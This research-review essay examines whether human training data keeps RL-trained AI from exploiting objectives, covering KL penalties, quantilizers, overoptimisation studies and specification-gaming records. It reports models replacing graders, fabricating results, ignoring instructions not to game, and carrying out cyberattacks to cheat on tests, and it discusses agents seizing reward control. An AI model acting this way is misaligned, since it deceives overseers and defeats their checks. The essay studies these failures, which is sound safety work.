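A KL penalty measures how far a trained model has moved from its base model, but the base model only imitates people. In *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) argue that an agent can stay close to its base model and still do things that those people would never do. They ask whether a limit on KL divergence would prevent strategies that earn nearly the maximum reward, which worry them most because a capable agent's strategies could include seizing control of the reward signal.

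### Close to the imitator, far from the person

Suppose a person never presses a certain button, and an imitator of that person presses it once in 200 opportunities. The person's KL divergence from the imitator is only about 0.005 nats, so the imitation is excellent by the usual standard. An agent that presses the button at the same rate as the imitator has zero divergence from the imitator but infinite divergence from the person, because it sometimes does something the person never does.

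Cohen and colleagues use a counterexample of this form to show that two policies can each be very close to an imitator in KL divergence and still be infinitely far from each other. This is possible because KL divergence does not obey the triangle inequality, the rule by which two towns that are each within a mile of a third are at most two miles apart.

Imitation learning heavily penalises a model for giving a low probability to something people did, but only lightly for giving a little probability to something they never do. An imitator therefore tends to give some probability to actions that no person would take. A KL penalty towards the imitator penalises these actions by only a finite amount, which a large enough reward can outweigh.

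### Paying once to switch

The counterexample shows that an agent can stay close to an imitator of humans without staying close to humans. Cohen and colleagues also give reasons to expect that a capable agent would exploit this gap. In a situation unlike anything in its data, a careful imitator is uncertain what people would do, so it gives some probability to behaviour they would never choose. It gives more of that probability to simple behaviour, because careful predictors favour simple explanations. RL can then find whichever of these behaviours earns the most reward. The policy "get as much reward as possible" is simple to describe, even if carrying it out takes great skill, so the imitator has trouble ruling it out.

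A small example shows why the switch can add little divergence. Suppose an imitator assigns a probability of 2⁻²⁰, about one in a million, to people in this situation repeating some action X forever. Otherwise, it gives X a probability of 0.1% at each step. The table shows how much divergence an agent adds by doing X at every step.

| Step | Imitator's probability for X | Added divergence |
|---|---|---|
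| 1 | 0.1% | 6.9 nats |
| 2 | 0.2% | 6.2 nats |
| 3 | 49% | 0.7 nats |
| 4 | 99.9% | 0.001 nats |

The imitator predicts each action from the ones before it, including the agent's own. After two repeats, it assigns about equal probability to "X forever" and the alternative, and by the fourth step it assigns almost all the probability to "X forever". The agent's total divergence from the imitator therefore stays below 13.9 nats even if it repeats X a million times.

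Cohen and colleagues prove a general version for Solomonoff induction, an idealised predictor that treats every possible program as a candidate explanation of its data and gives a program of n bits a prior weight of 2⁻ⁿ. Their Theorem 1 concerns the moment when some event E happens for the first time. For any reward below the best achievable, some policy earns more than that and has a divergence from the imitator, by their proof, of less than

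( K(U) + K(E) + K(s) + d ) · ln 2 nats.

Here K(U) is the length in bits of the shortest program that computes the reward, and K(E) is the length of the shortest program that recognises the event. s is the reward target multiplied by the probability the predictor assigned to the history so far. Changing the target slightly can often make s simpler. The constant d is small.

The proof pairs every program that explains human behaviour with a slightly longer one that behaves identically until E happens and then maximises reward. Data from before E can't distinguish the two, so it never makes the longer program less probable relative to the shorter one.

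The bound doesn't grow with the time the agent spends acting afterwards. More human data tightens the constraint only indirectly, by reducing the number of simple events that have not yet happened, and Cohen and colleagues prove that this number falls extraordinarily slowly. An agent can also copy the imitator without adding any divergence until a suitable event occurs, which leaves its whole divergence budget for the switch.

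### A teacher that says nothing

To see whether a real language model leaves openings like this, Cohen and colleagues had Mixtral-8x7B, a freely available base model, write a conversation between a teacher and a student. They used RL to train an agent to adjust the teacher's words. A small sentiment model scored each of the student's replies from 0 to 1 for how positive it was, and the agent received that score as its reward. The conversation ended at 256 tokens.

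The unmodified Mixtral was also the reference policy. A fixed penalty per token was hard to tune, because it either became negligible once the agent found a rewarding strategy or kept the agent from learning anything. The team therefore gave the agent a fixed divergence budget of either 10 or 20 nats per conversation.

With a budget of 20 nats, the teacher learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing too, and the sentiment model gave each empty reply a neutral score of 0.5. Silent turns use very few tokens, so many more of them fit into a conversation, and the neutral scores added up. The teacher also switched from double to single line spacing to fit in more turns. With 10 nats, the budget was too small for the change in spacing, and the teacher fell silent less reliably. In both cases, it used much of its budget in the first few turns, as in the example of action X.

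The team then used another language model, GPT-3.5-turbo, to compare pairs of transcripts. It rated the base model's teacher better than the 10-nat teacher in 84.7% of comparisons and better than the 20-nat teacher in 88.7%. It rated the 10-nat teacher better than the 20-nat one in 82.3%, so a larger budget made the teaching worse.

A limit of ten nats is looser than it sounds. By the ln(1/p) rule from the first chess example, it can allow behaviour that the base model shows in only one conversation in e¹⁰, or about 22,000. Twenty nats can allow behaviour it shows in one in 485 million. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 conversations in the training data has a teacher who repeatedly says nothing to remarks like "I didn't want to bother you". If they are right, the agent is further from the people who wrote the data than from Mixtral. But this is a guess, because they did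 not search the data. The web has plenty of blank worksheets and broken transcripts, so silence may be more common in training text than in classrooms.

The total budget matters more than the average per token. Spread over 256 tokens, 10 nats is only 0.04 nats per token. When the team doubled the length to 512 tokens with the same total budget, empty replies remained about as frequent with 10 nats and became more frequent with 20, even though the average per token was halved. Switching to empty replies uses some of the budget, but continuing them uses almost none, so a longer conversation contains more of them. A limit per token would be much looser for long answers. At 0.04 nats per token, an answer of 65,000 tokens, the maximum length in DeepSeek-R1-Zero's later training, could use 2,600 nats.

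The experiment is modest evidence for the larger theory. Solomonoff induction is uncomputable, and Mixtral is at best a rough approximation of it. The experiment used one toy task and seven training runs, one of which the team discarded because the agent had not learned to earn much reward. Silence is a simple strategy and probably close to the best available, but it isn't simple because it maximises reward. As Cohen and colleagues acknowledge, the experiment does not test the theory's claim that maximising reward is itself a simple policy. It does show that RL can turn an unlikely but simple pattern in a base model into an agent's normal behaviour.

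Training practice has also changed since then. Cohen and colleagues wrote that all the leading language models had a KL penalty towards a base model, but Ackermann and colleagues cite GLM-4.5 and Olmo as recent models whose developers left it out. Such penalties do sometimes work, as when one kept Zhao and colleagues' programming model from exploiting its grader.

### Rewards that rise and then fall

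Cohen and colleagues offer their argument as one explanation for reward overoptimisation, in which training against an imperfect reward first improves a model's real performance and then damages it. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this effect in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Because human judgements are expensive, they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges and treated its score as the "gold" reward. They then trained smaller reward models on its preferences and optimised language models against the smaller ones.

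With d as the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy, the gold reward closely followed

d · (α − β · d)

when the language model wrote n answers and the small reward model picked the best. The constants α and β depend on the reward model. By this formula, the gain peaks at d = α/2β and is gone at twice that distance, or four times the divergence. RL followed a similar curve, with ln d in place of the last d. Larger reward models and more preference data gave better results.

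In most of these experiments, Gao and colleagues used no KL penalty. Adding one did not improve the gold reward at any given divergence, so the penalty had much the same effect as stopping training early, though they cautioned that this result might depend on their settings. They also found that RL used far more divergence than picking the best of n answers, so nats are a poor measure for comparing how hard two methods have optimised. They warned that a tiny, well-aimed change could alter a model's behaviour a lot within a small KL budget. The silent teacher is an example of a large change in behaviour within a small budget.

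A reasonable divergence budget depends on how much human preference data the reward model was trained on. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (September 2026), Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias found that the achievable gain grows roughly as the square root of the smaller of K, the budget, and ln M, where M is the number of human comparisons between answers. Their formula closely fitted experiments with up to 300,000 comparisons. It implies that ten times as much preference data supports only about 2.3 more nats of divergence. Diverging further than the data supports brings no reliable extra gain and risks overoptimisation.

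### Rare behaviour at almost no cost

Aouad and colleagues' theory assumes that answer quality follows a normal distribution, in which extreme values are very rare. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) studies what happens if errors in the reward are heavy-tailed, meaning that huge errors are rare, but far less rare than under a normal distribution.

For example, suppose a base model's chance of writing an answer with a reward above t is 1/t². The base model then scores more than a million points about once in a trillion answers. An agent that gives such an answer once in 10,000 conversations, and otherwise copies the base model, raises its average reward by at least 100 points. Its KL divergence from the base model is only about 0.002 nats, because KL divergence is an average over conversations and the agent behaves like the base model in 9,999 of every 10,000.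 A divergence this small doesn't rule out serious harm in the remaining conversation.

Kwa and colleagues proved that when errors in the reward are heavy-tailed, some policies earn arbitrarily high reward with almost no KL divergence from the base model, while being no more useful than it. If the errors are light-tailed and independent of real usefulness, weakening the KL penalty makes the policy more useful, without limit in their model.

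Kwa and colleagues then tested two publicly available reward models and found mostly light tails. A direct search for text with very high rewards found only modest scores, on text so improbable that using it 1% of the time would add about 13 nats of divergence from the base model and raise the average reward by less than 0.03 points. Heavy tails therefore probably don't explain the overoptimisation that Gao and colleagues measured. Kwa and colleagues suspect that the reward model's errors in that study were related to usefulness, so that the answers it overrated also tended to be bad.

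Capping the reward rules out this failure but not the one Cohen and colleagues describe, since their theorem already assumes a reward between 0 and 1. Capping can also distort tasks such as trading stocks, where real gains and losses are heavy-tailed.

Pass-or-fail rewards are capped, but they don't distinguish exploits from legitimate solutions. Ideal training keeps the passing answers to a problem in their original proportions, as with the textbook and unusual solutions discussed earlier. *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) applies this to exploits. If one in a hundred of a base model's passing programs is an exploit, the same will be true after training. On a problem where only exploits pass, training will reward only exploits.

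### Penalising where an agent ends up

Small changes in action can also build up until an agent reaches situations that its base policy almost never would. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) gives the example of a simulated insulin pump whose reward puts too much weight on saving money. At each step the trained policy gives only slightly less insulin than the base policy, but over time the patient's glucose rises far above the healthy range.

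One proposal is to penalise differences in a policy's occupancy measure, which is how often it reaches each situation and takes each action there, and to replace KL divergence with χ² divergence. The χ² divergence is the average of π/p − 1 under the new policy, where π and p are the new and base probabilities. If the agent always takes an action with a base probability of 1 in 22,000, the KL divergence is about 10 nats but the χ² divergence is about 22,000, so χ² penalises very unlikely behaviour much more heavily.

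The table shows the true reward in three simulations. Higher numbers, meaning those closer to zero, are better.

| Training | Traffic (thousands) | Glucose (thousands) | Pandemic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy | −2.28 | −72.6 | −12.26 |
| Flawed reward, no penalty | −57.38 | −599.0 | −29.57 |
| KL penalty on actions | −1.33 | −73.4 | −12.20 |
| KL penalty on occupancy | −1.25 | −48.9 | −11.73 |
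| χ² penalty on occupancy | −1.15 | −47.6 | −11.17 |
| Training on the true reward | −0.93 | −43.4 | −2.65 |

Every penalty prevented the collapse, but in the glucose and pandemic simulations only the occupancy penalties clearly improved on the base policy. Most of the gain for glucose came from penalising occupancy, and using χ² instead of KL added little. For each method, Laidlaw and colleagues report the penalty strength that gave the best true reward, which a designer who knows only the flawed reward could not identify.

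Penalties on actions and on occupancy are equivalent for a chatbot that writes a single reply, but they differ once an agent uses tools or holds long conversations. Penalizing occupancy wouldn't by itself solve the problem of the silent teacher, because Cohen and colleagues already counted divergence over the whole conversation. A χ² penalty would make the switch harder. In the example of action X, the penalty would rise from 14 nats to about a million, or about a thousand after the square root that Laidlaw and colleagues apply. But useful ideas that are just as unlikely under the base model would receive the same penalty.

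Another approach corrects the reward instead of limiting the agent's distance from the base model. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) tested a reward model designed to avoid overrating unfamiliar answers. A KL penalty greatly improved the language model's performance with an ordinary reward model but worsened it with the pessimistic one.

### Limits on every action

KL divergence is an average, so it can stay small even when a few rare actions become much more likely than they were under the base policy. Quantilizers avoid this by limiting how much more likely any single action can become. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) announced the paper in which Jessica Taylor proposed them, with the example of an agent that tries to make money on the stock market and doesn't care whether it causes a crash. A quantilizer ranks the actions its base policy might take by expected reward, then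 picks at random from the top fraction q, weighted by their base probabilities.

No action can then become more than 1/q times as likely as under the base policy. With q at 1%, a disaster that the base policy causes once in a million times can happen at most once in 10,000. The KL divergence is at most ln 100, or 4.6 nats. The 1/q limit is a stronger guarantee than a 4.6-nat KL budget because it holds for every outcome, but it still depends on the base policy. If an imitator gives a one-in-a-million chance to something a person would never do, the quantilizer may do it as often as once in 10,000 times.

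Cohen and colleagues propose fixing the imitator instead, using an earlier design from *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021). This imitator considers many models of the person and keeps the most credible ones. It takes each action with the lowest probability that any of these models assigns to it, and asks the person for help with the remaining probability. Suppose it keeps two models. One gives 60% to action A and 40% to B, and the other gives 50% to A, 45% to B and 5% to C. The imitator then takes A 50% of the time and B 40% of the time, never takes C, and asks for help the remaining 10% of the time.

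If the true model of the person is among the credible ones, the imitator never gives an action a higher probability than the person does. An agent within 10 nats of this imitator is therefore also within 10 nats of the person. This fixes the problem in the button example. The agent can still do things that the person does very rarely. Cohen and colleagues summarise the new principle as "Don't do anything I mightn't do".

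Cohen, Hutter and Nanda tested their imitator on the toy problem of recommending restaurants to a travel agency's three fussy clients. It chose among about half a million models of the agent who normally did the job. Over 32,768 time steps, it asked for help about 487 times, or on roughly 4% of the recommendations, and no client quit in any of 20 runs. Nobody has found a practical way to build such an imitator for language models. Cohen and colleagues suggest that a group of separately trained models might approximate it, but they are reluctant to rely on this where a catastrophe could happen, because the group might miss an important possibility.

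They also accept that staying close to people could limit what a superhuman system achieves. In a discussion of *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* on the forum LessWrong, one commenter pressed this point, arguing that people can judge a wider range of results than of actions. A person might rightly reward an AI for curing malaria even if it took some steps that no person would have tried. Another commenter compared the silent teacher to the tiny changes to an image that can fool a classifier, and suggested checking whether a text looks normal both word by word and in summary. An empty conversation would probably fail the second check.

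*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, April 2026) uses the same uncertainty about new situations to make an agent cautious. The agent receives rewards between 0 and 1 but believes that a large loss, −L, is possible. After a long run of good rewards, it has little to gain from a novel plan and a lot to lose. When its expected reward falls below a fixed threshold, it hands control to a trusted mentor, such as a person. Its caution comes from the predictor's inability to rule out simple possibilities, which an optimiser can exploit in Theorem 1.

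Ebtekar and Cohen proved that the agent eventually does at least about as well as its best mentor, while asking for help less and less often. They also proved that, if L is large enough, the agent never causes a simple kind of event before a mentor does. The required L doubles with each extra bit needed to describe the event. The design is uncomputable, and they have not tested an approximation. It also treats good surprises like bad ones, so the agent may be unable to achieve something that none of its mentors can. The agent might also build a successor without the handcuffs, which a mentor might be unable to stop.

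## What do records of specification gaming show about human data?

Specification gaming, also called reward hacking, means scoring well on a stated objective in a way the designers did not intend. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) compares it to a student copying another student's homework. Some recorded cases come from systems trained without human data, and others from language models trained on human text. If human data keeps a system near familiar strategies, the language models should game their objectives less often, or at least in more familiar ways.

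### Two catalogues

Victoria Krakovna, a researcher at DeepMind, started a public list of specification gaming cases in April 2018 with 30 examples. Anyone can submit a case, and she keeps those that are clearly exploits and not just surprising behaviour. A 2024 copy of the spreadsheet, *Specification Gaming Examples*, has around 70 entries.

The other main catalogue covers digital evolution, in which a program makes random changes to many candidate designs, scores them and breeds from the best. For *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018), Lehman, Clune and colleagues asked researchers in the field for anecdotes, received 90 and published 32. The evolutionary searches had no human examples to imitate, although people chose how to represent the designs and how to score them.

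Karl Sims tried to evolve simulated creatures that could walk, and scored them by average speed over ten seconds. They grew tall and rigid and fell over. When he tried to evolve jumping, some creatures knocked the corners of two body parts together, triggering a simulator error that threw them into the air. In 1997, Robert Feldt evolved software to brake aircraft landing on a carrier. Near-perfect solutions appeared almost at once. They scored well by applying a force too large for the computer to store, which the simulator sometimes recorded as zero. Physicists looking for low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms got one with every atom at the same point.

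An engineer would hardly consider braking an aircraft as violently as possible, so a model trained on engineers' designs would assign that solution a tiny probability. The early catalogues show what a search can find when no human prior steers it away from such solutions.

### Exploits by language models

*Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), by METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI systems, reports a different kind of exploit in OpenAI's o3, a language model trained with RL to reason at length. When asked to write a fast program for a calculation, o3 wrote one that looked up the answer the grader had already computed. In another task, it replaced the grader with a version that always gave full marks.

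Cases like these suggest that human data changes the kind of exploits systems find more than it prevents them. If so, a system trained without human data would exploit bugs in a simulator's physics, while one trained on human text would take the shortcuts a dishonest programmer might take. The table compares six cases.

| Exploit | Human data | Might a person have thought of it? | Produced by |
|---|---|---|---|
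| Simulated creatures knocked body parts together and a simulator error threw them upwards | None | Only after finding the bug | Evolutionary search |
| Aircraft brakes applied a force so large that the simulator recorded zero | None | A programmer might | Evolutionary search |
| A boat in a racing game circled to collect power-ups and never finished | None | Yes, many players collect points this way | RL |
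| GenProg, a program-repair algorithm, deleted the files holding the correct answers | A program to edit, but no examples to imitate | Yes | Evolutionary search |
| o3 replaced the grader with one that gave full marks | Human text | Yes | RL on a language model |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero made up test results for a model it had not trained | Human text | Yes | RL on a language model |

The third column is a judgement, and Lehman and colleagues warn that hindsight makes surprising results look more predictable than they were. The last column also needs careful reading for language models, because they received no reward for their scores in these evaluations. METR therefore infers that they learned to game similar tasks during training.

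### Where the pattern breaks down

GenProg is a difficult case for the hypothesis because it had no examples of how people program, yet it found shortcuts that a dishonest programmer would recognise. It repairs faulty programs by evolving changes to them and keeping the versions that pass the most tests. When researchers gave it a faulty sorting program and tested whether the output was in order, it made the program return an empty list, which the tests accepted. In other experiments, the tests compared each program's output with correct answers stored in files. One version deleted the files, and the grader then gave every version a perfect score.

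In experiments on learning from examples, the same kind of exploit also appears both with and without human data. Lehman and colleagues describe neural networks that were evolved to tell food from poison. The researchers had always presented food and poison in turn, so the networks ignored the objects and alternated between eating and not eating. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, a survey for MIRI (Rogero 2026), describes image models trained without RL to recognise pneumonia in chest scans. The models learned which hospitals had more cases and identified the hospital instead, and they did much worse on unfamiliar scans.

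Language models can also find exploits that a dishonest person would be unlikely to choose, such as the silent teacher's empty messages or the brackets that confused an AI judge. To give its models a "Nerdy" personality, OpenAI trained them with a reward model that happened to favour answers mentioning goblins and gremlins. According to Rogero, several versions of ChatGPT then kept mentioning such creatures. A person trying to impress a reader dishonestly would be more likely to flatter the reader or invent facts than to mention goblins.

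These cases suggest that the kind of exploit depends heavily on what does the scoring. A program graded by tests can pass by tampering with the tests, whether evolution or a language model wrote it. A learned judge makes errors that its designers do not know about, and a model can learn to exploit them during training even if it started from human text. The apparent change in the kind of exploit may therefore be due largely to the move from simulated bodies to programming tasks.

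A fairer test would give an evolutionary algorithm and a language model the same tasks, some in a faulty physics simulator and some graded by faulty tests. Judges could sort the exploits by type without knowing which system produced them. If both systems exploited the simulator's physics and both tampered with the tests, human data would not explain the difference between the eras. The hypothesis would also fail if human-trained models rarely gamed anything after equally strong optimisation, because human data would then be preventing exploits.

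### What the catalogues leave out

A catalogue of specification gaming cannot show how common gaming is, because nobody knows how many runs the entries came from. If human data made exploits ten times rarer per run, but developers did a hundred times as many runs and inspected them just as carefully, they would record ten times as many exploits.

The entries are also there because somebody found them surprising. A researcher whose evolved program took a dull shortcut had little reason to report it, so physics bugs are probably over-represented among the early cases. Since 2025 the bias has partly shifted toward tampering with programming tasks, because researchers have built many tests specifically to catch it.

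Reports that include frequencies can have the same problem. Anthropic warned in 2026 that some of its estimates came from a search for interesting failures, often in scenarios tailored to particular models. Differences between models might therefore partly reflect how thoroughly the researchers searched for failures in each one.

Even for a single model, the rate of gaming depends heavily on the task. METR found that o3 gamed 0.7% of runs on HCAST, a large collection of mostly software tasks. On RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, gaming was more than 43 times as common, which implies a rate of at least 30%. METR suggests that this may be because o3 could see the whole scoring function on RE-Bench, though those tasks were also harder and used different supporting software. Because the rate varies this much within one model, we can learn almost nothing about the effect of human data from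 the raw number of cases in 1997 and 2025.

### Rates before and after reinforcement learning

Comparing related models on the same tasks avoids much of this difficulty. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) compared two DeepSeek models with the same architecture and pretraining. After pretraining, DeepSeek-V3 learned mainly by imitating chosen answers, while DeepSeek-R1-Zero went straight to RL. On multi-step tasks with tools, V3 exploited the grading in 0.6% of cases and R1-Zero in 13.9%.

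If each task in a longer chain counts separately, these percentages would fit 1 case in 180 for V3 and 25 in 180 for R1-Zero. The difference is unlikely to be due to chance, but it doesn't isolate the effect of RL. V3's later training on chosen answers may have discouraged gaming, and Thaman did not test the base model both started from.

In one such exploit, R1-Zero was supposed to prepare data, train a model and report its accuracy. It read the program that checked submissions and found that the program never opened the trained model. It then made up plausible scores and submitted an empty file, reasoning that a valid submission took priority because time was short. Across the benchmark, 72% of the exploits came with an explicit rationale.

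In *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026) tested four pairs of models before and after RL. Several of their eight settings let a model behave like a dishonest employee. For example, a sales agent could reach its quota by recording an invalid sale, and a customer-service agent could withhold the rating link from unhappy customers.

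All four models gamed their objectives more often after RL, with increases of 32% to 170%. The average rate roughly quadrupled in the coding settings and rose by 43% in the others. This fits the developers' use of coding and mathematics problems for much of the RL. OLMo's rate rose the least. Its earlier version had already imitated the reasoning of two RL-trained models, so it may have picked up some of their tendency to game before its own RL began.

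Some of the increase reflects greater ability. Before RL, the models had trouble making progress in the more complicated settings, and a model that cannot work through a task may never get far enough to exploit it. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues also could not tell whether the models had practised similar exploits during RL or had learned a general style of reasoning that made such exploits more likely.

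Longer reasoning at inference time had a weaker effect on gaming than RL did. All six models in that test gamed more often with high reasoning effort than with low, but the error bars overlapped for three of them. Two Claude models gamed at least as often with no reasoning as with high effort.

Exploits are probably also more common when the honest solution is hard. As in the earlier Bayes' rule example, when honest attempts rarely work, exploits make up a larger share of the successes, so RL mostly reinforces exploits. Thaman found that models that almost never used exploits on the standard tasks used them more often on harder versions. A human-like habit of solving problems honestly may therefore last only while honest attempts often succeed.

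### Where the exploits come from

Human text can supply the knowledge that an exploit requires. In *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026) trained four language models on synthetic documents about how a common testing program works, including facts that made it possible to fake a pass. They then trained the models with RL on 1,461 difficult programming tasks, using a grader that could be fooled in this way. All four models came to game the grader, although the prompt during RL did not mention gaming.

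Two of the models mostly used one way of faking a pass, and a third mostly used another. The documents gave them several exploits, and RL mainly reinforced whichever worked for each model.

Hu and colleagues then gave programs by two of these models to other coding agents as examples. With ten examples from one of the models, Claude Opus 4.7 used a confirmed exploit in 85% of its own programs, while GPT-5.5 did so in 0.4%. When the examples came from a model that had received only the documents, or only RL, almost none of the agents' programs contained an exploit. This is indirect evidence that the exploits depended on both the documents and RL. The results also mean that a system can learn to game by imitating examples that contain exploits.

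Human text also gives language models some understanding of what their designers want. METR points out that the boat in the racing game had no general knowledge of what a race is, so it could not have known it was gaming anything. But o3 answered "no" all ten times METR asked it whether one of its plans to game a task followed the user's intentions.

This understanding does not reliably stop a model from gaming a task, even when the prompt tells it not to. The table shows how often three models gamed their tasks with and without such an instruction. The o3 figures come from METR's experiments, as Rogero reproduces them. The Claude figures come from *Reward Hacking*, a summary of Anthropic's April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview.

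| Model and tasks | No instruction | Told not to game |
|---|---|---|
| o3, one programming task | 80% | 70% to 95%, depending on the wording |
| Claude Opus 4.6, impossible coding problems | 45.0% | 37.5% |
| Claude Mythos Preview, impossible coding problems | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, impossible computer-use tasks | 24.0% | 31.6% |
| Claude Mythos Preview, impossible computer-use tasks | 13.3% | 3.8% |

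METR ran o3 only 20 times with each wording, so the differences between wordings could be due to chance. But Mythos Preview gamed less than Opus 4.6 on both kinds of task and responded better to the instruction. Both models had learned from human text, so something else, such as later training, must explain the improvement.

*BAITBENCH* (2026) found similar resistance to instructions. It planted shortcuts in artificial machine-learning tasks, and seven leading agents gamed the task in 57.1% of their runs. A prompt stressing valid methods lowered the rate by only 6.2 percentage points, and the agents often submitted solutions they had recognised as invalid.

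Specification gaming can be far rarer in ordinary use than in tests designed to elicit it. Anthropic's *System Card* (September 2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports that the model worked around safeguards or permission checks in fewer than 0.01% of the completions Anthropic monitored internally. The model was also less likely than earlier models to ignore explicit constraints or falsely claim to have finished tasks.

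### When human data does prevent gaming

Human data can prevent an exploit if training keeps the system close to that data. Laidlaw and colleagues argue that designers choose a measure because it tracks their real goal under the behaviour they have in mind. In their traffic simulation, higher average speed is correlated with shorter commutes as long as cars drive roughly as people do, so a penalty for departing from a model of human driving kept the measure useful. The KL penalty in the earlier programming experiment also worked, but it removed most of the gain in accuracy. Starting from human data without any penalty gives much weaker protection, as the rises after RL suggest.

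Fixing the grader can work just as well without keeping the system near human behaviour. Thaman made the exploits harder, partly by restricting which files the agents could read, which cut the exploit rate from about 6.5% to 0.8% without lowering success on the tasks. Lehman and colleagues report that researchers using GenProg eventually got properly repaired programs after closing the loopholes. So the same fix helped both with and without human data, though designers have to find the loopholes first.

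### Familiar ideas, unusual conduct

Whether o3's exploits count as familiar depends on whether familiarity means that people would recognise a strategy or that they often use it. Programmers would immediately recognise the strategy of changing a test to make it pass. But METR also paid people to do its tasks, with more money for better scores, and knows of only one case in which a person gamed a task the way the models did. People had easier ways to cheat, such as starting the clock late, and a few did. Even so, a model that games every run of a task is using an idea that people had first but behaving very differently from the people who attempted such tasks.

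An exploit that people understand can also be dangerous. Rogero writes that in July 2026, OpenAI models carried out cyberattacks on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and benchmarks, and on several other victims. The models were apparently trying to cheat on tests OpenAI had set them. Breaking into a computer to steal the answers is an old human strategy, and a model can learn about it from human text.

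## Are the mathematical results found by AI built from familiar ideas?

Language models now solve mathematical problems that people could not. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, working with the company's internal Claude models, proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the prime numbers. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) calls it arguably the most famous open problem in mathematics.

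Open problems are a good test of how much human data limits a system, because a computer can check a proof however strange it is, and a model usually can't copy the solution from its training text. Some "open" problems, though, have forgotten solutions. Quanta Magazine (2026) reports that a website listing the problems of the mathematician Paul Erdős marked 111 of them as solved between January 2024 and August 2025, but that people had solved some of these years earlier.

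So far, specialists mostly describe the AI solutions as known techniques combined in ways nobody had tried. Whether that makes them familiar depends on which kind of novelty we mean. A new result is a previously unknown fact or object. A new combination joins techniques that were already used separately. A new concept is a method or definition that people go on to use for other problems.

### Cap sets

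A cap set is a collection of lists of n digits, each digit being 0, 1 or 2, in which no three different lists add up to a multiple of 3 in every position. The size of the largest cap set grows roughly as Cⁿ, and mathematicians want to know the constant C.

In 2016, a new proof showed that C is at most 2.756, far below what earlier proofs had allowed. The Cambridge mathematician Timothy Gowers, in *What sort of maths are LLMs good at?* (2026), remembers the proof as a surprise. He says its method was "utterly different" from anything he had thought of trying, and that a flurry of work followed as people learned what else it could do. The method was a new concept by the definition above.

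DeepMind's FunSearch approached C from below by building larger cap sets. In *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models*, Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues (2023) wrote a short program that starts with an empty collection and keeps adding the highest-priority list that doesn't break the rule. A language model writes only the function that sets the priorities. A checker runs the program and scores it by the size of the cap set. FunSearch then puts two of the better functions into the model's next prompt and asks for another. The model never changes, so all the improvement comes from selecting programs and showing the model better examples.

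With eight digits there are 6,561 lists, and FunSearch found a cap set of 512 of them, more than anyone had found before. Only 4 of 140 runs found a set this large. The new set shares some properties with the Hill cap, the largest possible cap set for six digits. In a related search, Romera-Paredes and colleagues noticed that one of FunSearch's functions treated twelve digits as four groups of three. When they limited the search to structures with this kind of symmetry, the lower bound on C rose from 2.2184 to 2.2202. FunSearch produced new results whose structure people could recognise and build on.

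Romera-Paredes and colleagues think the programs are readable partly because the language model learned from human code. But FunSearch also favoured shorter programs when it chose examples for the prompt, which would encourage simple solutions even without human data. The team did not separate the two effects.

A solution can also be simple without being one that people use. FunSearch found a rule for packing items into bins as they arrive. A common rule puts each item into the fullest bin that has room. FunSearch's rule does this only if the item leaves almost no gap, and otherwise usually chooses a bin with more space. On the largest test, the common rule used 3.79% more bins than a theoretical minimum, and FunSearch's rule used 0.03% more.

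### Programs that search for solutions

Multiplying two 4×4 matrices (tables of numbers) takes 64 multiplications by the school method and 49 by a method Volker Strassen found in 1969. DeepMind has looked for methods that need fewer, both with and without human data. AlphaTensor, a relative of AlphaZero, learned to search for them as a game, without human examples. It found a method with 47 multiplications that works in arithmetic where the only numbers are 0 and 1. AlphaEvolve, the successor to FunSearch, found one with 48 that works for complex numbers (*Lectures on AI for Mathematics*, 2026).

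| System | What it proposes | Source of the proposals | What the checker scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaTensor | The next step of a multiplication method | A network trained without human examples | The number of multiplications |
| FunSearch | One function of up to 10 to 20 lines | A language model, sampled about a million times | The solution the program builds |
| AlphaEvolve | A whole program of up to hundreds of lines | Language models, sampled thousands of times | Often, the best solution the program can find in a fixed time |

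AlphaEvolve matched the best known method for 38 of 54 matrix sizes, improved on it for 14 and fell short on two. Its methods don't necessarily look more human than AlphaTensor's, because its language model often writes a program that searches for the solution instead of writing the solution itself. A programmer might recognise the search program, but the multiplication method it finds is a large table of numbers that nobody would have written down. Human data therefore influences the search much more than the solution.

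People also supply much of the mathematics. In *Improving the matrix multiplication exponent with modern optimization and AlphaEvolve*, a 2026 paper on very large matrices, the researchers already had an optimisation program. It calculates how fast the work of multiplying matrices must grow with their size. AlphaEvolve rewrote the program to lower that figure, running each version for about five hours.

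In *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025) tried AlphaEvolve on 67 problems. The team, which included the mathematician Terence Tao, reports that AlphaEvolve rediscovered the best known solution in most cases and improved on it in several. They found it excellent when the difficulty was finding "the right combination of standard ideas", but thought it was probably the wrong tool for problems that need a deep new insight.

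One of their examples concerns Kakeya sets, which contain a line in every direction and which mathematicians try to make as small as possible. In a four-dimensional finite space, AlphaEvolve's construction was similar to the best known one inside a three-dimensional part of the space and, apart from trivial changes of variable, identical to it everywhere else. Any improvement was in a minor term of the formula for the set's size. The team had not given AlphaEvolve the paper with the earlier construction, but that paper may have been in its language model's training data. The resemblance could therefore come from human data, or from the problem itself, as with the openings that both AlphaZero and human players use.

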